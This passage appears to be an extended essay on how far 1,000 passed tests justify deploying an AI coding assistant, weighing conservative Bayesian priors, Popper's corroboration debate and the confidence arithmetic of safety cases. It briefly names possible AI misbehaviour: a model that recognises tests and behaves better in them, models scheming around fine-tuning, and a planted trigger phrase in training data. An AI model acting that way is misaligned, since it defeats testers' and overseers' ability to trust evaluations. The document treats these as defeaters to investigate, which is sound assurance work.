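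A worst-case prior is the worst case only for the question it was designed for. The prior that gives 0.974 also gives the assistant a 0.949 posterior probability of being flawless, but the minimum is 0.9, because the fault might be so rare that passing 1,000 tests is almost no evidence against it. A company might quote 0.949 as a second cautious figure, which would be too optimistic. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to self-driving cars, warns that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question leads to errors that are always optimistic.

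The bottom row of the table contains zeros even after 1,000 passed tests because a company that has stated no beliefs has not excluded a prior that is completely certain of a 50% failure rate. Someone with this prior would regard the 1,000 passes as incredible luck, expect half of all future tasks to go wrong, and give the assistant almost no chance of passing the next 1,000 tests. Salako and Muhammad discuss a similar zero, which can arise after a failure, and call it misguided to object that the method is too conservative. In their view, the zero correctly shows that the stated evidence is too weak to exclude the unfavourable conclusion.

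The logic is right, but the zero reflects how little the company has said and would be a poor summary of 1,000 clean tests. The rule of three can give a useful bound from the same record without a prior because it guarantees nothing about what this assistant will do next.

The company can also avoid the zero without claiming that the assistant might be flawless. If it can justify an even chance that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands is 0.75. For the next 10,000, it is only 0.22, which is low but realistic for a system that will probably fail sometimes.

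A single failure proves that the system is not flawless, so Strigini and Povyakalo's worst-case figure falls to zero. They regard this as an advantage, because engineers normally withdraw a product with a reputation for perfection when it fails and look for the fault. To get a positive figure after a failure, Salako and Muhammad require evidence that the system is very reliable but imperfect.

After a repair, the company might want to forget the failure and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and David Wright, who showed that it is more cautious to keep the old results and assume that the repair changed nothing. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give 99% confidence in surviving the next 46. With one failure, the total rises to 9,229. Under a conservative prior that matches the uniform one only in the probabilities it gives to three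 ranges of failure rates, the same confidence requires 46,861 demands with no failures or 52,320 with one.

### Where the 0.9 must come from

The 0.9 is a prior, so it can't come from the 1,000 tests. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. One is a record of fault-free products made by the same process, much as Bertolino and Strigini proposed. The other is the percentage of faults that the company's checks have caught in the past. If the company also knows how many faults to expect before the checks, it can use that percentage to calculate a probability that none remain.

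A track record has to be fairly long to give high confidence in a new product. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to a development method, counting projects instead of tests. For a 0.9 probability that the new assistant is flawless, the company would need eight flawless earlier ones, all similar enough to it to count as the same kind of product. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity for software, and thought their calculation was probably optimistic.

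It is hard to know that earlier products were flawless, so Strigini and Povyakalo replace "flawless" with a very low failure rate. If the company is 90% confident in a rate of 1 in 10 million, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands is 0.926, practically the same as before. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, it drops to 0.84. So the earlier products need not have been perfect, but they must have run for a very long time with hardly any failures, and AI assistants don't usually have that history.

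Safety standards prescribe stricter development practices for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good practice is evidence that a program may have no faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate. They also complained that hardly anyone had collected data on how well the practices work, or on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed experiments to test whether meeting a standard justifies confidence that software has no faults, and whether that confidence justifies predicting that it will operate without failure.

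Mathematical proof can justify high confidence in small programs. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof did not yet give practically complete assurance for any application. By 2009 researchers had formally verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and Salako and Muhammad cite this work as an example of evidence that can support an assessor's prior. A proof still applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. To prove "never writes vulnerable code", somebody would first have to define vulnerable code precisely.

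The 0.9 is harder to justify for a trained network than for a conventional program. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that a safety case can only set out the reasons a system is safe, not create them. They think it may be infeasible to find such reasons for AI systems, which lack the structure and design that could provide them. They also mention placing a component within a larger system where it needs little or no trust. For instance, the company might pass everything the assistant writes through a small, separately verified program that rejects certain dangerous constructions. It could then try to justify the 0.9 for that program, and claim only that those constructions will never reach a customer.

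## Whether past passes can guide a decision to deploy

If the company releases the coding assistant, customers will give it about 10,000 tasks that nobody has tried yet. Popper wrote in his autobiography that the degree of corroboration is only a "report on the quality of past performance" and that nobody could use it to predict future performance. In the same passage he called it a rational guide to practice. Critics have argued since the 1960s that he could not consistently hold both views.

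### Salmon's objection

In *Rational Prediction*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon (1981) describes a physicist who bet a flight attendant that a boy's helium balloon would move forward when their plane accelerated. It did, and he won. His prediction also tested the theory that everything loose in the cabin moves towards the back. Researchers testing a theory can find a false prediction as valuable as a true one, because they learn from it, but someone who bets on a prediction needs it to be true.

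While the company tests the assistant, it is in the same position as the researchers, because finding a vulnerable output would be useful. Once it deploys the assistant, it is more like the physicist with his bet, except that customers bear much of any loss. Salmon's example of high stakes is the first nuclear reactor. Before the scientists in Chicago started it, they had to predict whether they could control the chain reaction.

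His argument against Popper, applied to the assistant, runs as follows.

1. Reports of passed tests are about the past, and by themselves imply nothing about the next task.
2. To get a prediction, the company has to add a general premise, such as "the assistant never writes vulnerable code".
3. Infinitely many general premises fit the record, including "it writes secure code until its release and vulnerable code afterwards", and they make incompatible predictions.
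4. Popper would choose the best-corroborated premise. But if corroboration only describes past performance, it gives no reason to expect better predictions from that premise than from its rivals.

Salmon is not asking for certainty. He complains that Popper has given no reason at all for the choice.

John Watkins, a follower of Popper, had already replied to an earlier version of the objection. He wrote that someone who must act on one of two hypotheses should choose the better corroborated one because there is "nothing else to go on". Salmon answers that there are other ways to choose, such as tossing a coin or picking the hypothesis with fewer letters. Watkins must have meant that there is no other *rational* basis for choosing, but this assumes that corroboration is a rational basis, which is the point in dispute. Popper's remark that he knew of nothing more rational than critical discussion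 doesn't answer the objection either. Salmon says that if no method of prediction has any justification, one could use the same words to defend believing fortune cookies.

Popper also insisted that corroboration statements have no "predictive import". Salmon replies that they have no predictive *content* but can still have predictive import. A "No smoking" notice, for example, contains no statement about the future, but it may well affect what happens in the room. Similarly, a rule to act on the best-corroborated claim determines which predictions people trust, so Popper's followers have to defend the rule. A safety standard that required companies to deploy only the most severely tested systems would contain no forecast, but the behavior of those systems would still affect the public.

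### Lakatos's inductive principle

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos was much closer to Popper, and wanted to repair his theory rather than replace it. In *Popper on Demarcation and Induction*, he compares Popper's method to the rules of a game. A theory that survives severe tests earns the title "corroborated", but nothing in the rules connects that title with truth. Lakatos asked Popper to add the conjecture that a higher degree of corroboration is a fallible sign that a theory is closer to the truth. He compares corroboration to the birds above Columbus's ship, which were valuable as a possible sign of land.

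Lakatos admitted that this principle was thin. Nobody can check a theory's corroboration against the truth, whereas Columbus could find out whether the birds had misled him. Lakatos expected Popper to reply with Bertrand Russell's joke that postulating what we want has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". Popper later said that corroboration can justify choosing a theory, because it bears on which theory seems closer to the truth. Lakatos welcomed this, but thought it presupposed the principle that Popper still refused to state.

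Engineers can state a version of Lakatos's principle with more content. The company might conjecture that assistants which pass tests like these usually behave as well in use as they did in the tests. It could compare the test results of earlier assistants with what customers found. If assistants with clean records had often gone on to write vulnerable code, that would be evidence against the conjecture. This version is closer to Columbus's birds than Lakatos's own principle is, because experience can count against it. But using earlier assistants as a guide to a new one is induction, which a strict follower of Popper can't accept.

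### Preferring a claim without relying on it

Popper replies in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) and in *The Problem of Induction* (1953), parts of which date from 1974. He argues that we should not *rely* on any theory when we act, because nobody can show that any theory is true or reliable, but that we should *prefer* the best-tested theory as a basis for action. We can't avoid choosing, since "even inaction is a kind of action", and the rational choice is the theory that has come through critical discussion best. He adds that this gives us no good reason to expect the choice to succeed. Popper therefore accepts much of what Salmon says, but denies that a rational choice needs the kind of support Salmon asks for.

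Popper gives another version of the reply, which he credits to the philosopher David Miller. In this version, we consider only the proposal, such as "deploy the assistant", and not which theory to act on. We should criticise the proposal as severely as we can, using our best-tested theories, and adopt it if it survives. Popper justifies using those theories in the same way as before, because deciding to criticise a medical proposal with modern medicine instead of phrenology is itself a practical decision. He admits that this starts an infinite regress, but calls it "transparently harmless". Salmon was not satisfied, since Popper was defending his method by appealing to it. Salmon suspected that Popper found the rule obvious because, as a realist, he already believed that the world is regular.

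In *Critical Rationalism in Theory and Practice*, Miller (2007) develops the idea that theories rule out courses of action but do not generate them. For instance, security engineers know enough about stolen passwords to rule out releasing an assistant that writes passwords into public code. Miller also observes that false theories mostly do little harm, because we can discard them, while some practical mistakes are irreversible. He therefore favours proposals whose unwanted effects people can undo. The company could follow this advice without estimating any probabilities by releasing the assistant to a few customers and having engineers check its code before anyone runs it.

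The method is less helpful when more than one proposal survives. Miller's example is a choice between aspirin, which has a good record against headaches, and mackerel and marmalade macaroons, which nobody has tried. Under his theory, a decision is more rational the more severely we criticise all the options, and being untested is not in itself a reason to reject one. He suspects that biochemistry already rules the macaroons out. Trained networks have no obvious counterpart to biochemistry, so there may be no well-tested theory that rules out releasing an untested assistant, even though the lack of tests seems an excellent reason not to release it.

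Miller then supposes that both remedies have been thoroughly tested, and that aspirin works 99% of the time and macaroons 2%. Even here he finds the preference for aspirin hard to explain, because today's headache might be one of the 2%. He tries the explanation that a prudent person insures against the rare outcome, which costs less than insuring against the common one, and then assumes that the common outcome will happen. He has "grave doubts" about this. It seems only to pass the problem to the insurer, who has to judge how likely a claim is before setting the premium. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism*, Miller (2014) concedes that Popper's approach, unlike the Bayesian one, has no extensively developed account of decisions under uncertainty and risk.

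Frederick (2020) argues in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* that Popper conceded too much to induction. He argues that a requirement to act on the best-tested theory makes sense only if we expect that theory to keep succeeding, and that it conflicts with Popper's advice to try to refute our best theories. He points out that Edison produced his electric light although scientists unanimously thought it impossible. He concludes that rationality permits us to act either on the best-tested theory or against it.

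Frederick's view is consistent, but it would make safety cases pointless. A company could release an assistant that had failed most of its tests, and a regulator could not call the decision irrational. Edison's freedom to ignore expert opinion was harmless because the likely result was a failed experiment. A red team also acts against the claim that a system is safe, but does so before customers depend on the system.

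### When holding back is an option

Watkins's reply covered only the case where the two hypotheses are on a par in their gains and losses. He accepted that they often differ in this respect, and they usually do in deployment decisions.

Suppose a vulnerable output costs $100,000 on average, and withholding the assistant costs $50,000 in lost business. Three reviewers agree that the assistant passed all 1,000 tests and that the tests are typical of real use. They differ only in the prior probability they give to the assistant never failing, and each spreads the rest evenly over all failure rates.

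| Lump on "never fails" | Popper's degree of corroboration | Vulnerable outputs to expect in 10,000 uses | Expected loss from deploying | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.01 | $1,000 | Deploy |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.9 | $90,000 | Hold back |
| 0 | 0.998 | 10 | $1 million | Hold back |

The degree of corroboration and the severity of the tests are the same in every row. The option with the lower expected loss changes when the lump of prior probability is about 0.019. The decision therefore depends on whether the reviewers' prior is above or below that figure, which cannot be determined from a corroboration report.

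Popper's rule is to act on the best-corroborated claim, which here means deploying the assistant. The claim that it fails once in 10,000 tasks fits the clean record fairly well, but the claim that it never fails is better corroborated because it made that record certain and rules out more possible results. However, the rule would still favor deploying if each vulnerable output cost $100 million, because the size of the loss doesn't affect how well the claim has been tested.

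Miller's method of elimination takes losses into account but doesn't determine whether to deploy the assistant. If the assistant never fails, holding it back wastes $50,000. If it fails once in 10,000 tasks, the company should expect one vulnerable output, so deploying costs twice as much as holding back. An assistant with that failure rate has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so the passes hardly count against that rate. A critic can therefore object to either proposal with a claim that has survived testing, and the method provides no way to weigh the two objections.

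The decision does not always depend on the missing number. If a vulnerable output cost only $1,000, the three expected losses would be $10, $900 and $10,000, and all three reviewers would deploy. Someone who refuses to use priors could reach the same decision from the 95% bound on the failure rate, 0.003. Even at that rate, the 30 vulnerable outputs would cost $30,000, which is less than the cost of holding back. But this reasoning still treats a bound from past tests as a guide to future use, which Popper's account of corroboration does not allow.

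Popper was right that inaction is a kind of action. If the company holds the assistant back, customers will keep using some older tool. Suppose that tool writes two vulnerable outputs in 10,000 uses. Holding the assistant back then costs $250,000 in total, and the reviewer with a lump of 0.01 should deploy. That reviewer could also ask for more tests. In the original example, about 360 further clean results would reduce the expected loss from deploying to $50,000.

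### The Popper–Miller argument

A follower of Popper might object that the probabilities in this calculation only appear to concern future tasks. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (1983) argued that evidence never raises the probability of the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

Let S be "the assistant is safe" and E be "it passed the test". S is logically equivalent to a combination of two claims:

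- S or E: the assistant is safe or it passed.
- S or not E: the assistant is safe or it did not pass.

The pass proves "S or E" outright. "S or not E" amounts to "if it passed, it is safe", which seems to be just what we have to add to the test result to get the conclusion that the assistant is safe. It also has no content in common with E, in the sense that nothing follows from both of them except truths of logic. The rise in the probability of S is exactly the sum of the changes in the probabilities of these two claims, and the change for the second is

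P(S or not E | E) − P(S or not E) = −(1 − P(S | E)) × (1 − P(E))

The right-hand side can never be positive. For a test with a miss rate of 0.1, a prior probability of safety of 0.5 and a safe system that always passes, the figures are:

| Claim | Probability before the pass | Probability after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.91 | +0.41 |
| Safe or passed | 0.55 | 1.00 | +0.45 |
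| Safe or did not pass | 0.95 | 0.91 | −0.04 |

The pass has made the assistant more likely to be safe, but on this analysis the whole increase comes from the part of the safety claim that follows from the pass. The part that goes beyond the evidence has become slightly less probable. Popper and Miller concluded that no evidence gives inductive support to any claim.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but the negative change does not mean that anyone has learned anything bad about the assistant. The claim "safe or did not pass" is true of every system that fails the test, however dangerous. Before the test, there was a 45% chance that the assistant would fail and make the claim true in this way. The pass rules that out, so the claim is now true only if the assistant is safe, and its probability falls to 0.91.

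Critics have mostly attacked the way the argument divides the hypothesis. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reports an objection by Burke Townsend to treating the positive change as "deductive support". On that view almost any evidence supports almost any hypothesis, even one that it refutes. Take the claim that the assistant failed the test because of a file upload, with a prior of 0.2. A pass refutes it. But the claim "it failed because of a file upload, or it passed" rises from 0.75 to 1, so by this standard the refuted claim has received deductive support of 0.25. (Popper and Miller did not themselves use the term for this quantity, although Gillies did.)

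*On the alleged impossibility of inductive probability* (1988) distinguishes purely deductive support from support for a claim that the evidence implies. A pass implies "safe or passed", but it does not follow that its support for "safe" is purely deductive.

It also seems wrong to say that only "safe or did not pass" goes beyond the evidence. The test record does not imply that "the next task will go well", because nobody has set that task yet. Still, for the reviewer with a lump of 0.01, the 1,000 passes raise the probability of this claim from 0.505 to 0.9999. Popper and Miller could divide this claim too and again find a part that becomes less probable. But their division treats "the next task will go well or the assistant passed its tests" as part of what the prediction says, which few people would accept. Gemes's stricter definition of the parts of a claim would exclude it.

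Even if we accepted the division, the argument would not change the decision, because the probability of safety after the pass is still 0.91. A company calculating an expected loss would use the remaining 0.09 whether or not the rise from 0.5 is called "inductive".

### The probability reading has the same gap

Salmon's question is also hard for Bayesians, because Bayes' theorem doesn't require 1,000 past passes to make the next one more likely. If the reviewers had treated the tasks as independent with a known failure rate, the passes would not have changed their estimate of the chance of another pass. If they had expected the assistant to behave well only until its release, the passes would have strengthened that expectation. In the earlier table, the passes make future success more likely because the reviewers assumed that tests and real use share one unknown failure rate.

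Small doubts about that assumption can reverse the decision. Suppose the reviewer with a lump of 0.5 still thinks, after the tests, that there is a 1% chance that real use is quite different and the assistant will fail on one task in 100 there. This adds one expected vulnerable output over the 10,000 uses and raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $101,000, which makes holding back the cheaper option. A chance of about 0.5% would be enough to reverse the decision. The reviewer can't estimate this chance from the clean record, just as they can't estimate the share of unsafe systems that recognise tests from it. Conservative Bayesian inference does not remove the problem, since its worst cases also assume that future demands resemble the tests.

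Both readings therefore depend on an assumption that the test record doesn't supply. A Bayesian has to state it as a number, which others can dispute. Under Popper's rule nobody has to state it, so the rule seems to require less than it does.

In the first section of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper argued against any principle that would fill the gap. Suppose the company appeals to the principle that systems which pass varied tests usually do well in use. If it learned this from earlier systems, it needs a second principle to justify applying their record to the new one, then a third to justify the second, and so on without end. The company can avoid this regress only by claiming to know some principle independently of experience, and Popper thought nobody was entitled to that claim.

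Bayesians have more than one answer. Jeffreys in effect accepted a starting point that experience can't prove when he adopted his simplicity postulate on the grounds that science could not do without something like it. Followers of Savage can avoid claiming any principle of induction, because they use Bayes' theorem only to work out which opinions are consistent with each other. Suppose someone gives "never fails" a prior probability of 0.01, spreads the rest evenly over the possible failure rates, and believes the tests are typical. To be consistent, they must give "never fails" a probability of 0.91 after 1,000 passes. As with a valid deduction, the conclusion is only as good as the premises. This avoids a regress because nobody has claimed that the premises are justified.

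Bayesians often add that evidence brings people with different priors together, but this happens only if those people agree about how the tests relate to real use and all gave "never fails" some probability to begin with. For example, after 100,000 clean tests, someone who initially gave "never fails" a probability of 0.5 would now give it 0.99999, and someone who initially gave it 0.01 would now give it 0.999.

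Lakatos thought the regress argument defeats only a principle offered as proven. A principle offered as a conjecture doesn't need a proof, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Popper had already defended critical discussion against the regress in much the same way. It is hard to see why the regress should defeat the assumption that the future will resemble the past but not the assumption that we should criticise proposals with well-tested theories.

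Norton (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, judges that Popper's attempt to do without induction was bound to fail because science is thoroughly inductive. He blames philosophers for failing to explain why induction works. His own explanation, the material theory of induction, is that particular facts, rather than universal rules, justify inductive inferences. For the coding assistant, one such fact might be that the company drew its test tasks at random from last month's customer requests. This would justify expecting similar results next month only if customers keep asking for similar things. The company can't be sure of that before it deploys the assistant, but it can compare new requests with the old ones as they arrive and withdraw the assistant if the new ones start to differ.

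## What each reading supports in a safety case

After 1,000 clean tests, the company still has to write the safety case for its coding assistant. Safety engineers often draw such a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Claims rest on subclaims, and a *side-claim* states what must be true for those subclaims to be enough. For example, clean tests support a claim about customers' tasks only if the tests resemble those tasks.

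A small version of the company's case could contain five claims:

1. Test result: the assistant wrote no vulnerable code in 1,000 test tasks.
2. Test quality: an assistant with a serious fault would probably have failed these tests.
3. Failure rate: fewer than 3 customer tasks in 1,000 lead to vulnerable code.
4. Absence of a dangerous capability: the assistant cannot break into a well-protected computer system by itself.
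5. Acceptable risk: the company may release the assistant for 10,000 uses.

The third claim rests on the first two, and the fifth rests on the third and fourth. For the fourth claim, suppose testers told the assistant 300 times to break into practice systems, and it never succeeded. The table gives a wording that each reading supports and one that overstates the evidence.

| Claim | Probability reading | Corroboration reading | Overstatement |
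|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | "Given how often our checking program errs, all 1,000 outputs were probably secure." | "Our checking program found no vulnerable code in 1,000 outputs." | "The assistant writes secure code." |
| Test quality | "Averaged over the faults we consider possible, an unsafe assistant had a 20% chance of passing." | "A fault in 1 task in 100 would almost certainly have shown up. A fault in 1 in 10,000 probably would not." | "We tested the assistant rigorously." |
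| Failure rate | "On our stated prior, and if the tests resemble real use, there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3 in 1,000." | "If the tests resemble real use, an assistant with a rate of 3 in 1,000 or more had at most a 5% chance of this record." | "We are 95% sure that the assistant is safe." |
| Absence of a capability | "On our stated prior, there is a 95% chance that such attempts succeed less than once in 100." | "These testers, with these tools, failed 300 times out of 300." | "The assistant cannot break into computer systems." |
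| Acceptable risk | "On our stated prior, the expected harm is below our limit." | "The plan to release has survived the objections listed here." | "The tests show that the assistant is safe to release." |

Even the first claim goes a little beyond the log, which contains only what the checking program reported. Suppose the program misses one vulnerable output in ten, independently of the others. It would then have a 10% chance of missing a single vulnerable output and a 1 in 10 billion chance of missing all of them if there were ten. These figures describe the program and need no prior. To calculate the probability that all 1,000 outputs were secure, the company also needs a prior for how many were vulnerable.

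The second claim is about the miss rate, which both readings need. This is the chance that an incorrect program passes the tests. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with invented figures in which reviewers are 98.5% sure that a program is correct before testing. Because the specification or the oracle that judges the outputs may be wrong, the miss rate is 33%, and a pass raises the probability of correctness only to 99.5%. If the reviewers insist on a specification that is easy to test against, the oracle becomes more reliable and the miss rate falls to 13%. A pass then raises the probability of correctness to 99.85%, which is less than half a percentage point higher. A safety case that reported only this probability would hide most of the improvement in the tests.

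The third claim depends as much on the side-claim that the tests resemble real use as on the 1,000 passes. If the reviewers give the side-claim a probability of 0.9, they can guarantee a probability of only 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. A follower of Popper would instead list the side-claim as a separate conjecture and report how the company had tried to refute it, perhaps by comparing the test tasks with recent customer requests.

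The 300 failed break-ins support a much weaker claim than "cannot". An attacker who succeeds on average once in 200 attempts would have a 22% chance of failing 300 times in a row. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes inability arguments from control arguments. If the company can't support a claim of inability, it can make a control argument, accepting that the system could do harm and claiming that safeguards would prevent it. The company would then have to test the safeguards.

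For the final claim, the company needs a limit on harm as well as evidence. It also has to allow for a mistake in its own argument, which Bloomfield and Rushby do with the formula

R = P(argument right) × R(if right) + P(argument wrong) × R(if wrong)

Suppose the company expects one vulnerable output in 10,000 uses if its argument is right and 100 if it is wrong. If it is 95% confident in the argument, the overall risk R is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about six vulnerable outputs in 10,000 uses. Even if the assistant produced none when the argument is right, R would fall only to five. Raising confidence in the argument to 99% would lower R to about two.

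A corroboration report has no equivalent of this sum, but it can still give grounds to stop a release if a test has refuted a claim the plan depends on.

### Twenty claims at 95%

A real safety case has many more than five claims. Suppose it has twenty, all of them necessary to the argument, and reviewers give each a probability of 0.95. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

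0.95^20 = 0.36

So the reviewers can accept every claim and still think the argument probably contains a false one. To reach a probability of 0.95 for the whole argument, they would need about 0.997 for each claim.

Treating the twenty claims as independent is itself an assumption. If they are either all true or all false, the probability that all are true is 0.95. If no two can be false at once, it is 0, because the twenty error probabilities of 0.05 add up to 1. Without knowing how the claims depend on one another, the reviewers can conclude only that the probability is between 0 and 0.95.

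The figure of 0.36 is a lower limit on the probability that the assistant is safe, provided that the argument proves safety when all twenty claims are true. The other 0.64 isn't the chance of harm, because a false claim makes the argument fail but the assistant may be safe anyway. For instance, the company might wrongly believe that its test tasks were a random sample of customers' tasks, when customers' tasks are in fact easier. Still, a company can't do much with such a low limit.

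### The cyber misuse case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies this kind of calculation to a hypothetical argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Part of the argument concerns new types of attack, which the developer can't test for in advance. It claims instead that it would detect one and take the system offline within seven days. This rests on three subclaims:

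- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day
- the developer updates its safety case within five days of detection
- the system goes offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.

The probabilities assumed for illustration are 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 after allowing for side-claims. Multiplying them gives 0.22, and a further side-claim lowers the result to about 0.2. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which are 0.52, 0.19 and 0.44. Since they total more than 1, the confidence this method guarantees is zero.

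This small part of the case has seven components, counting the side-claims. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, by either method. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about future attacks, and the full safety case would have many more components. Because the inputs were made up, the 0.2 illustrates how quickly confidence falls but doesn't measure how dangerous any actual system is.

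To get better inputs, the authors tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. They used language models in place of the experts. The panel estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters was correct. The estimate was 19% for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, and between 62% and 73% for the others, such as "serious attacks may stay undisclosed". If the eight were independent, the chance that none was correct would be about 1 in 3,700. The authors expect further work on the case to reduce or remove most of the defeaters.

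Ten runs of the panel gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This reproducibility is weak evidence that the estimates are right, since the same models could make the same mistake ten times. The panel was also better calibrated than predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus on a selected set of forecasting questions. That is more relevant evidence, although predicting something that will soon be publicly known differs from judging whether a safety case has overlooked something.

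The paper suggests several remedies. A developer can support a claim in two different ways, so that the claim doesn't depend wholly on either. It can also include a probability in the claim. "The chance of more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1%" is easier to support than "there is no risk", so reviewers can be more confident in it. The developer can also ask people outside the company to attack the safety case, as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer. In one review of a missile defence system, outsiders found a risk of accidental launch, and someone involved said this was partly because they weren't biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

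These remedies improve the safety case more clearly than they improve the confidence figure attached to it. The paper compares confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster whose forecasts of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. Anyone can check the forecaster's record, but no comparable record exists for AI safety cases, so a figure of 95% remains a judgement. Practitioners seem aware of this problem. In a survey cited in the paper, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases viewed quantitative methods negatively, and one viewed them positively.

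### Different reasons for having several subclaims

Bloomfield and Rushby had recommended multiplying confidences in subclaims or adding doubts about them, but in 2025 they withdrew that advice for general use. Both calculations ignore why a claim has several subclaims. Under both, deleting a whole branch of the argument, including its evidence, raises the calculated confidence in the top claim, an absurd result that Bloomfield and Rushby had already noticed in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024).

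The new method uses a different rule for each kind of step. The table shows the results for a claim with three subclaims, held at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | Add the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
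| Each step builds on the one before | Multiply, with each later figure assuming that the earlier steps succeeded (here 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal share of the cases | Take the average | 0.85 |
| They cover the same ground, so the weaker ones add nothing | Take the highest | 0.9 |
| Each is a different, independent way to establish the claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The last rule suits a claim with two kinds of evidence. Suppose engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from an automatic analysis of the code. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. The engineers then multiply by their confidence that the methods are independent and sufficient. If that is 90%, their combined confidence drops from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 90% the analysis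 alone seemed to provide. The benefit of a second method can disappear if there is no good reason to think it fails independently of the first.

For the seven-day claim about cyberattacks, the new method gives the same 22% as before. Updating the safety case matters only after detection, and going offline comes last, so the right rule is to multiply the successive figures. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the product, which had looked like an approximation, is now exact.

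Averaging also needs care, because an average probability applies to one use rather than to all uses. Suppose the company divides "the assistant never writes vulnerable code" into twenty claims, one for each language it supports, and assigns each a probability of 0.95. If customers use the languages equally, the average of 0.95 is the probability that the next request will be in a language where the assistant has no fault. The original claim is true only if all twenty claims are true, and the probability of that is 0.36 if the faults are independent.

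The safety researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had found examples like this in which earlier methods gave implausible results. In one, a claim has twenty subclaims, and reviewers are very confident in all but one. With nineteen at 0.99 and one at 0.10, the average is 0.95, which barely reflects the very doubtful subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that reviewers should judge every subclaim true before anyone calculates anything, and that reviewers would have rejected the one at 0.10. This deals with the extreme case, but a subclaim at 0.7 might still be judged true. The average would then be 0.98, although the probability that all twenty are true would be only 0.58.

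In another example, a claim has two subclaims with confidences of 0.95 and 0.50, which average 0.725. Splitting the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 0.95, raises the average to 0.909. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because confidence in each smaller subclaim should be lower. A simpler reply is to weight the subclaims by how many cases they cover. The ten smaller subclaims then share the weight of the original, and the average stays at 0.725.

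### Eliminating reasons for doubt

Some philosophers and engineers measure confidence without using ordinary probability. In 1620 Francis Bacon proposed establishing a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed this into what he called Baconian probability, notably in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In his method, investigators list the circumstances that have tended to prove claims of a given kind false, in order of importance. They vary the first, then the first and second together, and so on. A claim that passes the first four of six such tests has a grade of four out of six.

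Baconian grades follow different rules from probabilities. A probability of zero means a claim is almost certainly false, whereas a grade of zero means only that nothing supports it yet. A claim and its negation can both have a grade of zero, which suits an assistant that nobody has tested.

Cohen's rule that a combination of claims is as well supported as its weakest member also avoids the problem of the twenty claims. He was interested in civil trials, where a plaintiff must show that each part of a case is more likely than not. If two independent parts each have a probability of 0.7, the probability of both is 0.49, and the plaintiff seems to lose after proving everything required. Under Cohen's rule, twenty safety claims with the same grade have that grade together. But a safety case with twenty weak points also gets the same grade as one with a single weak point, although the first seems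 much more likely to fail somewhere.

The software engineers John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein brought these ideas into safety engineering as *eliminative argumentation*. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the aim is to refute the claim that the system is unsafe, rather than to confirm that it is safe. Engineers list the defeaters, or reasons to doubt the safety argument, and eliminate as many as they can, gaining confidence with each one. They have used the approach on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

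Defeaters come in three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, and an *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence for it. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to think that the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. The company might list ten defeaters for the claim that fewer than 3 customer tasks in 1,000 lead to vulnerable code.

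| Defeater | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customers in a trial have already received vulnerable code at a higher rate | Engineers checked the trial's output by hand | Eliminated |
| The checking program overlooks common security holes | They ran it on code with known holes | Eliminated |
| The tests used a different version of the assistant | They compared the files | Eliminated |
| Many test tasks are copies of each other | They searched for duplicates | Eliminated |
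| The tasks appeared in the training data | Outsiders wrote them after training ended | Eliminated |
| Someone left failed runs out of the record | An auditor read the complete log | Eliminated |
| One task affected the next | Each task began in a fresh session | Eliminated |
| The assistant recognises tests and behaves better in them | None yet | Open |
| Customers' tasks will differ from the test tasks | None yet | Open |
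| A phrase planted in the training data triggers vulnerable code | None yet | Open |

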